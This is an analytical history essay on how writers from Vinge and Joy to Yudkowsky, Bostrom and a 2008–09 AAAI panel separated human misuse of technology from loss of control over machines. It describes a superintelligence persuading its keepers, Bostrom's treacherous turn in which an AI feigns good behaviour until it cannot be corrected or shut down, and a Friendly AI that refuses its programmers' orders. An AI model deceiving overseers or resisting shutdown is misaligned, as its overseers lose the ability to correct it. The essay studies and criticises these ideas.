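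If Vinge is right, the risk is structural, because people lose control of the machines by competing with one another, although none of them may mean any harm. But he gives no evidence that a safe machine must be weaker. Buyers want machines that do what they ask, and some safety rules would make a machine more useful to them. His argument works better for armies, which might accept a dangerous machine if the alternative was defeat.

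### A "rather sinister elite"

Vinge also considered another route to superintelligence, which he called intelligence amplification. Instead of building a separate mind, people would enhance their own with better computers, networks and eventually direct connections to the brain. He had hoped this would be safer, but one of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different version of the paper, leaves out the reviewer and gives the warning as Vinge's own.

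He found this plausible because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much kinder than one "based on fang and talon", so this part of the paper presents the human as more frightening than the machine.

Such an enhanced human is hard to classify. If a man used computers in his brain to dominate everyone else, that would be human misuse, because the machines would be serving a person's purpose. But other people would find him as difficult to outwit or switch off as a runaway computer. The two hackers in *True Names* are similar at the height of their power.

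The man's goals might also change after he connected himself to the machine. Vinge expects an enhanced mind to keep growing, and asks what "fellow-feeling" it could have with the soul it once was. The mind might end up with goals that would have horrified the man at the start. Any harm it then caused would resemble misalignment, but there would be no clear point at which the misuse had ended.

Elsewhere in the paper, Vinge blurs the two dangers without any such reason. Asking how bad the "Post-Human era" could be, he mentions human extinction and adds, in brackets, Drexler's thought that governments might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". A superintelligence killing everyone against its makers' wishes is a different danger from a government ordering obedient machines to do it, but Vinge connects them with the word "Or" and goes on to fates he finds scarier than extinction.

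### The passage in Kurzweil's book

In the autumn of 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with robotic technology and become nearly immortal. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) recalled that he was most troubled by a passage quoted in the book. The book revealed only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's.

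Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers what happens if people let them make all the decisions. In his scenario, people would come to depend on the machines without deliberately handing over power and without the machines seizing it. People would accept the machines' decisions because these brought better results, until society became too complicated for humans to run. By then, "turning them off would amount to suicide". Butler had made much the same point in 1863.

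Kaczynski then supposes that humans do keep control. Ordinary people might control their own cars and computers, but "a tiny elite" would control the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, while a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after the masses and engineer them to be content, but the masses would live like domestic animals.

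Kaczynski's passage separates human misuse from loss of machine control as sharply as Wiener had in 1954, since the danger from the elite depends on its machines obeying it. The passage is less convincing about who would be in charge, because it assumes that an elite must control large systems, "just as it is today", and doesn't consider whether voters or courts could restrain it. Kaczynski wanted to abolish modern technology altogether, which would remove both dangers but also most of modern medicine.

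Joy calls Kaczynski criminally insane but finds some merit in the passage. He says it describes "unintended consequences" and compares these to the overuse of antibiotics, which has produced resistant bacteria. The comparison fits people who slowly come to depend on machines, but not an elite that decides to exterminate everyone else, because the elite would intend that result. Joy may have meant that the machines' inventors wouldn't intend it, though that would make no difference to the victims.

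Joy doesn't return to the idea of an elite ruling through obedient machines, though he later worries that genetic engineering could threaten democracy by dividing humans into unequal species. He most fears people who start with very little power.

### From lone attackers to a robot species

Joy's own argument is about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected the new technologies to let individuals and small groups cause comparable destruction with knowledge alone. He thought this would give terrible power to "extreme individuals", and remarks that we're lucky Kaczynski "was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist". He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

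Self-replication would multiply the harm, because a bomb explodes only once but a replicator can go on spreading after its maker is dead. Joy has good reason to write of "accidents and abuses" together, since a replicator that escaped from a laboratory would spread in the same way as one that a terrorist released. In both cases, the people responsible might be unable to stop it, so the terrorist's misuse could end in a loss of control. But Joy also mentions weapons that would affect only a certain region or people with certain genes, and an attacker would still control a weapon of that kind.

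Intelligent robots fit this pattern badly. Joy thought they might be possible by 2030, after which it would be "only a small step to a robot species" that made evolved copies of itself and replaced humans. This scenario doesn't involve a terrorist. Copying doesn't explain why people would lose control either, since a million copies of an obedient robot would all obey. Joy's better reason is that engineers overestimate their design abilities, as he had learned from decades of trying to make software reliable. This is a worry about misalignment, which could occur in a single robot as easily as in a species.

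The Register (2000), a technology news site, noted that some people had seized on the Kaczynski quotation, and described Joy's main concern as destructive self-replication. This theme holds the essay together and lets Joy move from a terrorist with a plague to robots that replace humanity without saying that the danger has changed. It may also explain why he loses interest in the elite, whose machines would not need to copy themselves.

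Joy took his scenarios from several writers, and they differ in who or what causes the harm:

| What happens | Joy's source | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|
| People come to depend on machines they dare not switch off | Kaczynski | Structural risk that ends in loss of control |
| An elite controls the machines and has no use for anyone else | Kaczynski | Human misuse |
| Robot industries compete for land and energy until people can't afford to live | The roboticist Hans Moravec | Structural risk |
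| A biologist takes revenge by releasing a plague | Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague* | Human misuse |
| Replicators escape from a laboratory | Drexler | Loss of control |
| People download their minds into robots and lose their humanity | Kurzweil | Neither, because they choose it |

### Giving up the research

Joy proposes a single remedy for all these dangers. He first considers the "active shield" from *Engines of Creation*, a kind of immune system made of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators, whether they had escaped or been released on purpose. He objects that the shield might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, which would mean that a defence against misuse had itself got out of control.

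Joy concludes that the "only realistic alternative" is *relinquishment*, which means giving up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cites as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. These weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so developing them would have helped terrorists and hostile states. Joy admits that commercial technologies would be harder to give up. Governments would need to inspect companies on an unprecedented scale, which would somewhat weaken protections for privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report violations.

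The precedent is not very reassuring, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then for years secretly ran a huge programme to develop them.

If everyone complied, relinquishment would prevent both misuse and loss of control, because the dangerous machines wouldn't exist. If only most people complied, it would work better against Joy's robots than against his lone attackers. One hidden laboratory might be enough to make a plague, while building a robot species would probably require advanced chip factories and large companies, which inspectors could find more easily. Joy nevertheless takes his precedent for relinquishment from weapons.

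### Kurzweil's narrower proposal

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's concerns about self-replication and pointed out that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But he thought that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would drive the research underground and give terrorists and other irresponsible people "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Joy wanted relinquishment partly to keep this knowledge from such people, so the two disagreed about whether a ban would stop the research or only stop law-abiding researchers.

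The philosopher Max More had already called relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), but Kurzweil supported a "fine-grained" form of it, such as a proposed guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building anything that could replicate in a natural environment. He also favoured Merkle's broadcast architecture, a design in which replicators get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server rather than carrying them, so any that escaped could not multiply without the server.

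Making replicators depend on a server for their instructions is a good precaution against accidents, but an attacker could build replicators that carried their own. Kurzweil therefore adds regulators, technological "immune" responses and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He recognises that surveillance threatens privacy but doesn't discuss what a government might do with control of the server.

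His evidence that such defences can work comes from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He estimates that the damage viruses do is much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers and networks, and he expects people to respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill them. But average damage is a poor guide to the risk from gray goo, which might need to get past the defences only once. Nobody would recover from it and prepare for the next outbreak, as computer users can with viruses.

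Kurzweil also lists robots more intelligent than humans among the perils and asks who can be sure they will stay friendly. None of his remedies addresses this danger. A central server could withhold instructions from a mindless nanobot, but a machine like Vinge's prisoner might persuade the people running the server to release the instructions.

### "Out of hand altogether"

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid accused Joy of leaving society out of his account. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that people in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. They argued that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if each step after the first were trivial. Protesters, regulators and worried neighbours had slowed nuclear power, and boycotts were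 already slowing genetically modified crops.

Brown and Duguid returned to the subject in a longer essay, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), and noticed that Joy was describing different dangers. In their view, he worried less about technologies getting into "malicious hands" than about their getting "out of hand altogether". Their reading fits Joy's emphasis on self-replication but understates how much he feared extreme individuals. It also shows that a reader in 2001 could tell misuse from loss of control without formal categories.

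Their best argument against gray goo is that nothing replicates by itself. An invasive seaweed had spread across the floor of the Mediterranean, but only because it found suitable conditions and no predators. Artificial replicators would be much more fragile than seaweed, and Merkle had written that they worked only in carefully controlled surroundings. People could therefore limit replicators by controlling those surroundings, as public health officials do with disease.

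Brown and Duguid were much less convincing about robots. They thought machines could not learn in any significant way and were far from matching a five-year-old's command of language or common sense. They reported that experts at a conference in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. This part of their reply is no longer reassuring, because machines have since learned to converse and write software.

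The social restraints that Brown and Duguid describe work best against companies, which have customers and a legal address. A boycott can persuade a firm to stop selling a seed, but it would have no effect on an attacker working in secret or a superintelligence that had already escaped. Brown and Duguid call Joy's warning useful because it could prompt people to prevent what he predicts, and they don't claim that society is safe. They also fear that people who overestimate a threat will see civil liberties as a luxury. The response to machines would then give some humans too much power over others.

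### Abuse before accidents

The public remained interested in gray goo. University of Toronto Magazine describes how Michael Crichton used the idea in his novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny evolving robots infect people. The next year, Phoenix and Treder (2003) observed in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* that most of the frightening scenarios involved tiny manufacturing systems that ran amok or that people used to make destructive products. To prevent both, they proposed a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control. Such a factory could not crawl away, and its controllers could refuse to let it make weapons, but nothing in the design would stop controllers who wanted weapons themselves.

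In June 2004, Chris Phoenix and Drexler separated the two problems in their paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. According to the abstract, which Boing Boing (2004) quoted, nanotechnology-based manufacturing can be "inherently safe". The machinery doesn't need to be able to move about, use natural resources, mutate or replicate itself. Engineers could make the cheap products Drexler had promised in 1986 without building anything that could become gray goo.

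So a runaway replicator would be very unlikely to arise by accident, because somebody would have to set out to build one and overcome great difficulties. Weapons that didn't replicate would be easier to make and would attract more money. Phoenix and Drexler therefore considered deliberate abuse, and especially an arms race, a more urgent concern than runaway replication.

In the publisher's press release, ScienceBlog's *Nanotechnology pioneer slays grey goo myth*, Drexler says that runaway replicators, or gray goo, are "theoretically possible" but that nobody could build them with the tools of the time. He rejected the myth that molecular manufacturing required them. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that the fear had distracted people from strategic competition. The fear had also damaged his field's reputation, so he had an interest in calming the public. But he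 had already warned about states with obedient machines in the book that introduced the replicators, so he was not inventing a new danger to replace the embarrassing one of gray goo.

The ranking was reasonable for nanotechnology because engineers could leave out the dangerous feature, self-replication, and still have a useful factory. Nobody can make a superintelligence safe in the same way, because people would build it for the same intelligence that might let it escape.

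## Yudkowsky and Bostrom, 2000 to 2014: loss of control becomes a subject of its own

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, announced some new web pages (*Sites*, 1996). He said one of them gave an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He later became one of the best-known people warning that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but at first he feared what people would do to one another before a superintelligence existed to stop them.

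### A race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to build a *seed AI*, a program less intelligent than a human that would keep redesigning itself until it surpassed people. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, and he set out the technologies, money and people he thought the project would need.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out the human race. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He mentioned gray goo, the runaway replicators Drexler had warned about, but considered "nanowar", a form of human misuse, far more likely and far more deadly. He expected powerful organisations to rush to develop nanotechnological weapons and use them for blackmail or attack, while individuals tried to hack into the weapons or seize power.

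Yudkowsky chose AI by comparing estimates of when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He estimated about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for *uploading*, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. He thought investment could speed up AI enough to close its ten-year gap with nanotechnology, but that uploading was too far behind. The dates were guesses, and he admitted that he had trouble picturing how the invention of nanotechnology would lead to chaos.

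The plan also describes how to choose between actions. One multiplies the probability of each possible future by its value, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, action A has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity. For action B, the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. If a Singularity is worth 1, a nanowar is worth −*v* and any other future is worth 0, then A is worth 0.5 − 0.3*v* and B is worth 0.45 − 0.2*v*. B is therefore better if *v* is more than 0.5, that is, if a nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good.

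This calculation gives every Singularity the same value, and Yudkowsky wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about which kind they got. But if half of all superintelligences killed everyone, the probability of disaster under Action A would rise from 30 to 55 per cent, and speeding up AI could do more harm than good. In autobiographical essays from 2008, Yudkowsky explained that he had once expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was right and do it, a belief that would have given him no reason to count a Singularity as a possible disaster.

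In 1999 Yudkowsky worried more that humans would interfere with the machine. In his "nightmare scenario", the seed AI is ready to run, but the directors of the institute that built it lose their nerve or demand that the engineers add something like Asimov's Laws. Asked who should decide how to program the AI, he answered, "Well, me, of course", and then, more seriously, whoever knows the most about it. He thought such a person would be unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", and he considered that sufficient. He didn't want the directors, a government or even a vote of the whole planet to decide, because he considered it a question of engineering.

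Yudkowsky distrusted power, including his own, and hoped to keep anyone from using the project to gain it. But choosing the goals of a machine that will decide humanity's future gives an engineer a great deal of power, whether or not anyone calls the choice political.

The plan links the two dangers by proposing to hurry the development of one technology as a remedy for the misuse of another. The general's adviser who wants to switch on the machine tonight makes a similar argument, but hopes it will obey. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted the seed AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next".

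Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. People could build survival stations in space, so that someone would outlive a nanowar. Better still, programmers could design a seed AI in advance for the vastly faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through more possibilities. Its designers would probably understand it less well than an AI that relied on clever programming, but this didn't yet seem to trouble him.

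### A machine that wants to help

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which opened in July 2000. Less than a year later he was treating AI itself as a threat to human survival. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used *Friendly AI* to mean the project of making advanced machines that benefit people and don't harm them. He assumed that people could not restrain such a machine by force and that any method relying on its ignorance would eventually fail. The machine therefore had to want to be friendly, and he wrote that if it ever stopped wanting that, "you've already lost".

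Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called the "controlled ascent". The programmers would teach the AI to value its own growth, but only while they were checking its progress. If it made 50,000 improvements without a check, the value it placed on further growth would fall from, say, +1,000 to −100, and it would call the programmers. After 51,000, the value would fall to −10,000, and the AI would suspend itself until they arrived. The AI enforces these limits itself, so the safeguard works only while the AI still has the goals its programmers gave it.

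Yudkowsky still thought abuse of power was a human tendency, produced by evolution, that would not appear in a machine unless somebody put it there. He concluded that a Friendly AI should probably acquire as much power as it could, as fast as it could, though he wanted the AI to be able to judge this for itself. His argument is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to crave power as tyrants do, but it is less reassuring about a machine with a mistaken goal, which might seek power because power is useful.

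Yudkowsky also argued that a tool nobody can misuse would have to be aware of its own purpose, and would then no longer be a tool. His remedy for misuse was a Friendly AI, which might work enthusiastically on defences against nanotechnology but refuse to design weapons. It would refuse its programmers as readily as anyone else, and he compared such a mind to Martin Luther King's. A tyrant could not use this machine, but if its programmers had made a mistake that it didn't recognise, they could not simply order it to stop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung more cautiously suggest a machine that refuses to fight a war of conquest but still lets its operators switch it off.

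Like Good, Yudkowsky preferred one machine to many. He imagined a future in which every new superintelligence founds its own community. Most would be good, but sooner or later an aggressive one would swallow everybody who lacked impregnable defences. A ruling class with such defences, however, could torture trillions of people and nobody could intervene. He thought a "Sysop", a superintelligence that acted as an operating system for the whole solar system, would prevent both the aggression and the torture. It would do so only if it was friendly, since nothing would be left to oppose it.

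Yudkowsky still wanted AI to be developed before nanotechnology, but he now had a better argument for it. He argued that it was best to face the dangers of AI first, because a Friendly AI could help people deal with nanotechnology, while success with nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. He also expected that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the project. If so, a careful team would lose little time to a careless one. Vinge had assumed instead that safe machines would be at a disadvantage, and neither of them had much evidence.

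Delay might even make things worse. As computers became more powerful, building an AI would get easier, but making one friendly would take just as much insight. With enough computing power, programmers could evolve an AI by trial and error instead of designing it, and Yudkowsky thought this would make friendliness harder to achieve. This argument counts against the brute-force AI he had recommended in the earlier plan.

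Yudkowsky rejected Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies because it assumed a "we" that could act together. If law-abiding countries banned AI, he wrote, it would come within reach of defiant states, then of smaller factions and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". Joy had feared much the same people because the technology would do what they wanted. Yudkowsky instead expected a rogue state to care less about friendliness and so to build a machine that would escape its control and everyone else's. *Creating Friendly AI* barely treats the misuse of an obedient superintelligence as a danger.

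### Bostrom's list of ways to end the world

Yudkowsky supported his case with a ranking by Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) was already circulating. The paper defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of this definition, a tyranny that lasts forever can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

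Bostrom divided these risks into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and "crunches" leave humanity alive but permanently unable to develop further. In "shrieks", an advanced civilisation emerges but achieves only a narrow part of what would have been desirable. "Whimpers" are slow declines in which an advanced civilisation loses whatever made it valuable. He ranked the risks within each group roughly by probability, though he meant the ranking of bangs mainly as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first among the 11 bangs. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that will be shut down.

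Six of his entries bear on misuse or loss of control:

| Bostrom's entry | Whose purpose is served | Could those responsible stop it? | Remedy he mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (1st bang) | A malicious person's or a state's | Probably not, once replicators spread | Keep it from the wrong hands and develop defences |
| Badly programmed superintelligence (4th bang) | Nobody's | No, if it is powerful enough | None beyond avoiding the mistake |
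| Accidental gray goo (6th bang) | Nobody's | Probably not, once it spreads | Careful engineering, such as sealed laboratories |
| Takeover by an upload (1st shriek) | The upload's own | Nobody else could | None |
| Flawed superintelligence (2nd shriek) | Nobody's | No | None |
| Repressive world regime (3rd shriek) | The rulers' | Perhaps, but they don't want to | None |

The two entries on faulty superintelligence both describe misalignment that leads to loss of control, but the results differ. In the bang, somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, a superintelligence takes over and pursues whatever goals it has mistakenly been given, and some form of advanced civilisation survives.

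The repressive regime Bostrom describes is a case of human misuse. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals might form a world government reflecting only the "idiosyncratic values" of the machine's owners or designers. He suggests that such a regime might rest on sincere but mistaken religious or ethical convictions. Unlike Dubarle's state, which needs a public that doesn't understand the game, this group could rule because its machine was more powerful than everyone else put together.

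The upload is harder to classify as misuse or loss of control. A person's mind is copied into a computer and makes itself more and more intelligent until it can stop anyone else from doing the same. Bostrom calls the upload "egoistical", and it starts with the values of the person it came from. If it keeps them, the takeover resembles human misuse, except that the person and the machine are now the same. To everyone else it would look like a loss of control. Vinge's enhanced humans raised the same difficulty, and in both cases it comes from the scenario itself rather than the author's wording.

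Bostrom notices another overlap in his entry on gray goo, where he ranks accidents below malicious use but warns that the distinction between accidental and deliberate harm "can become blurred". His example is nuclear technology, which countries could use only in power stations. In practice they also build nuclear weapons, and keeping these on hair-trigger alert creates a risk of accidental war. A government might even make its weapons risky on purpose, so that an enemy fears a war that neither side would choose. Bostrom keeps his own categories clear and uses "blurred" to describe events in which deliberate choices help cause accidents.

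Bostrom also gave a reason to distrust intuitions about such risks. He argued that people learn about the future largely from fiction, so they may overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story. Heroes fighting off robot warriors make a better film than sudden extinction. This "good-story bias" may help explain why the fictional defence computers of the 1960s to 1980s always left survivors who could argue with them, though he offered no evidence on how much films affect people's estimates.

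### Whose wishes should the machine follow?

If a small group could choose a superintelligence's goals, making it do exactly what its programmers wanted would not be enough. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine work out what people in general would want under better conditions, and act on that. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, lists the conditions. People would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it did, consider all the arguments, and have more self-knowledge and self-control. The machine would act only as far as most people's wishes under these conditions agreed.

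Two of Yudkowsky's reasons for the proposal concerned human misuse. He didn't want the programmers to hijack the destiny of humankind. Under the 1999 plan, understanding the machine had been enough to entitle them to decide. He also didn't want to give people a motive to fight over what the programmers wrote. Every government would want to program a superintelligence that served its programmers, but there would be less to fight over if it did the same thing whoever programmed it.

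The proposal protects people only from programmers who choose to adopt it. A team able to build such a machine could instead tell it to follow the team's own wishes, and outsiders might struggle to know which instruction it had received. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that the program would also be enormously difficult to write and that human values might not converge. If they didn't, somebody would have to decide how the machine should handle the disagreements, and would then have the kind of power Yudkowsky was trying to deny the programmers.

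Yudkowsky soon had doubts. In his opening note, he predicted that the text would stay current until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight", then added that the insight took two days. According to the wiki, he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, though he wrote in the note that the text wasn't too far wrong. The restatement on Arbital recommends the proposal only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals. They would have to solve the control problem before they could safely share power this way.

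Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of failure in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. A *technical failure* occurs when programmers try to build the right thing and the machine does something else. He told a story, possibly a legend, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks and found that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A *philosophical failure* occurs when programmers build what they wanted but wanted the wrong thing. His example was communism, which many honest and intelligent people had supported before anyone had tried it.

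Technical failure is misalignment, while philosophical failure is closer to human misuse, because the machine serves its makers' purpose and that purpose is ruinous. Yudkowsky presents both as mistakes by well-meaning people, and in the chapter he writes far more about what machines might do than about what malicious owners might do with them. He had also stopped describing the AI's power as mainly a source of hope. He argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it could have some other use for their atoms.

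His institute's stated purpose had changed too. Its original plan had been to cause an intelligence explosion by 2010. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

### The control problem and the owner

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much wider audience. It contradicts the young Yudkowsky's belief that an intelligent machine would discover what was right and do it. According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about making paperclips. Instrumental convergence would still give such a machine a reason to take power and resources from people.

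The machine might also hide its intentions. In what Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, an AI behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it. Its behaviour during testing would then be poor evidence of safety. This makes Good's hope of asking a docile machine for advice look even riskier, since the machine might only be pretending to be docile.

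Bostrom sorts possible solutions into two kinds. *Capability control* limits what a machine can do, for example by confining it or installing tripwires that shut it down if it misbehaves. *Motivation selection* tries to give it goals that make it safe even when it is free to act. He considers capability control at best a temporary measure, for reasons similar to Vinge's, and devotes much of the book to the difficulty of choosing goals. For instance, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

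Bostrom separates the two dangers most clearly when he discusses agents, people or machines that act on someone else's behalf and may have interests of their own. The sponsors of an AI project have to worry that its developers will betray them, perhaps by keeping the machine for themselves. Organisations have long dealt with disloyal employees, and Bostrom thinks ordinary methods such as careful hiring and supervision can help. The developers have to worry that the superintelligence will betray them, and for this they need methods that nobody has yet invented. Wiener and Good had used "control" for both relationships, but Bostrom uses "control problem" only for the developers' problem with the machine.

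Bostrom's scheme deals with disloyal developers and a disloyal superintelligence, but not with the danger of both loyally serving a bad sponsor. If a dictator paid for the project, his developers never betrayed him and the superintelligence never betrayed them, both problems would be solved and the dictator could rule the world. Bostrom was well aware of this possibility. He argues elsewhere in the book that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. It could then form a *singleton*, a single world authority with no serious rivals.

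Bostrom's answer is mostly an appeal to principle. He writes that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggests that a company could promise in advance to share any profits above some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year, with everyone. Companies could make this promise easily, because few expect to earn that much. But a company that controlled a superintelligence might be powerful enough to break it.

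Bostrom has better arguments for cooperation between rival projects. Teams that fear losing a race may spend less on safety, so a dispute over who will own the machine can make loss of control more likely. Cooperation would slow the race and spread the benefits. He therefore connects human misuse and loss of control through their causes and remedies, but keeps a separate name for each.

Bostrom also returned to the question of whether AI or nanotechnology should come first. Other things being equal, he preferred superintelligence, for nearly the same reason Yudkowsky had given in 2001. But in Bostrom's book the order is one consideration among many, and he warns that haste would leave less time to solve the control problem. In 2002 he had ranked nanotechnological attack above badly programmed superintelligence. Twelve years later he called superintelligence quite possibly the most important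 and daunting challenge humanity has ever faced.

### "Who controls it" and "whether it can be controlled"

In May 2014, shortly before Bostrom's book appeared, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the distinction in one sentence of an article for the British newspaper *The Independent*. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it at all. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, to complain that people weren't taking the subject seriously enough.

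The sentence clearly distinguishes two senses of "control", which Good never did in the 1960s. It also assigns each danger to a period. That suits the article's nearer-term examples, such as autonomous weapons, which a government could misuse long before any machine was intelligent enough to escape its control. But if people turn out to be able to control a superintelligence, its long-term impact will also depend on who those people are.

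## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009: misuse as near-term, loss of control as unlikely

Five years before the article in *The Independent*, a panel of AI researchers had also separated the two dangers by timing. Its members treated misuse as a near-term problem and doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale.

### The panel and its task

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a study of how AI might affect society in the long term. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's 25 members were mostly well-known researchers, such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The panel did not include Vinge, Joy, Yudkowsky or Bostrom, who had done much to bring loss of control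 to public attention.

AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The panel's instructions cite Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and the "attention-catching plots" of popular films, and say the panel will report on "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. They also cover social, economic, legal and ethical issues, but don't mention criminals or hostile governments. The panel therefore started from a fear that was common outside the profession, and its members seem to have added the topic of misuse themselves.

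The members divided into three subgroups. David McAllester led the one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control, and David Waltz led the one on ethics and law. Milind Tambe's subgroup was to study the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and IJCAI's programme for a public briefing on 15 July 2009, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), still listed that as its subject. In the interim report a month later, the corresponding subgroup dealt with "shorter-term challenges". The dangers it discussed, including misuse, were therefore near-term by definition.

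After months of email and phone calls, the panel members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced urgent decisions after a sudden advance, while AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

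### Research for one danger, reassurance for the other

In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) describe "overall skepticism" in the control subgroup about the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a singularity or a "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They write that the public, science fiction writers and futurists tend to dwell on radical outcomes, and that popular novels and films have fuelled the fear of intelligent machines. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to direct attention to nearer-term problems that people could act on.

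The subgroup on shorter-term challenges discussed how "people, organizations, and hostile governments" might use AI for malevolent purposes. Its main example was malicious software that could learn. Such a program might collect information about someone through many channels, reason about them over a long period, and then do something costly, perhaps in secret. The subgroup recommended research on security, cryptography, and intrusion detection, and wanted it to begin before there was any evidence of such crimes.

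Wiener had separated the two dangers by cause in 1954. The panel also separated them by date and by how seriously scientists should take them, treating misuse as a matter for research policy and loss of control largely as a matter for public reassurance. These divisions need not coincide. The panel's scheme has no obvious place for a worm that its author cannot recall, which is a loss of control that could happen soon, or for a government that misuses a superintelligence in the distant future.

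The panel had no example of either danger. Horvitz and Selman write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet tried to use AI maliciously in the ways they described. There was still a reasonable case for treating the two dangers differently, because criminals and computer viruses already existed and malicious AI required only better tools, while a superintelligence required advances that nobody knew how to make. But slow progress is a reason to expect a danger later, and it doesn't show that the danger is unlikely. The chairs recommend explaining the scientists' comfort to the public by "sharing the rationale," but they give hardly any of it. AAAI's page on the panel lists no final report that might have supplied it.

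Members of the control subgroup still agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems might behave, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". This is a request for work on misalignment, since it concerns machines behaving in ways their makers did not expect, with no criminal involved. Some members also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its different kinds, which they thought would make it easier to judge how likely and dangerous each was.

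Two of the panel's subgroups considered smaller failures of control. The legal subgroup asked who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges wanted machines that could explain their goals and hand control back to people smoothly. The panel's scepticism was therefore only about large-scale loss of control. Horvitz and Selman don't discuss whether small failures might become large ones as people give machines more important work.

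### The newspaper's version

The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) introduced the panel to a much wider public a few weeks before the interim report came out. Its photograph of a robot that can plug itself into an electrical outlet carries the caption "Servant now, master later?" According to the article, the scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

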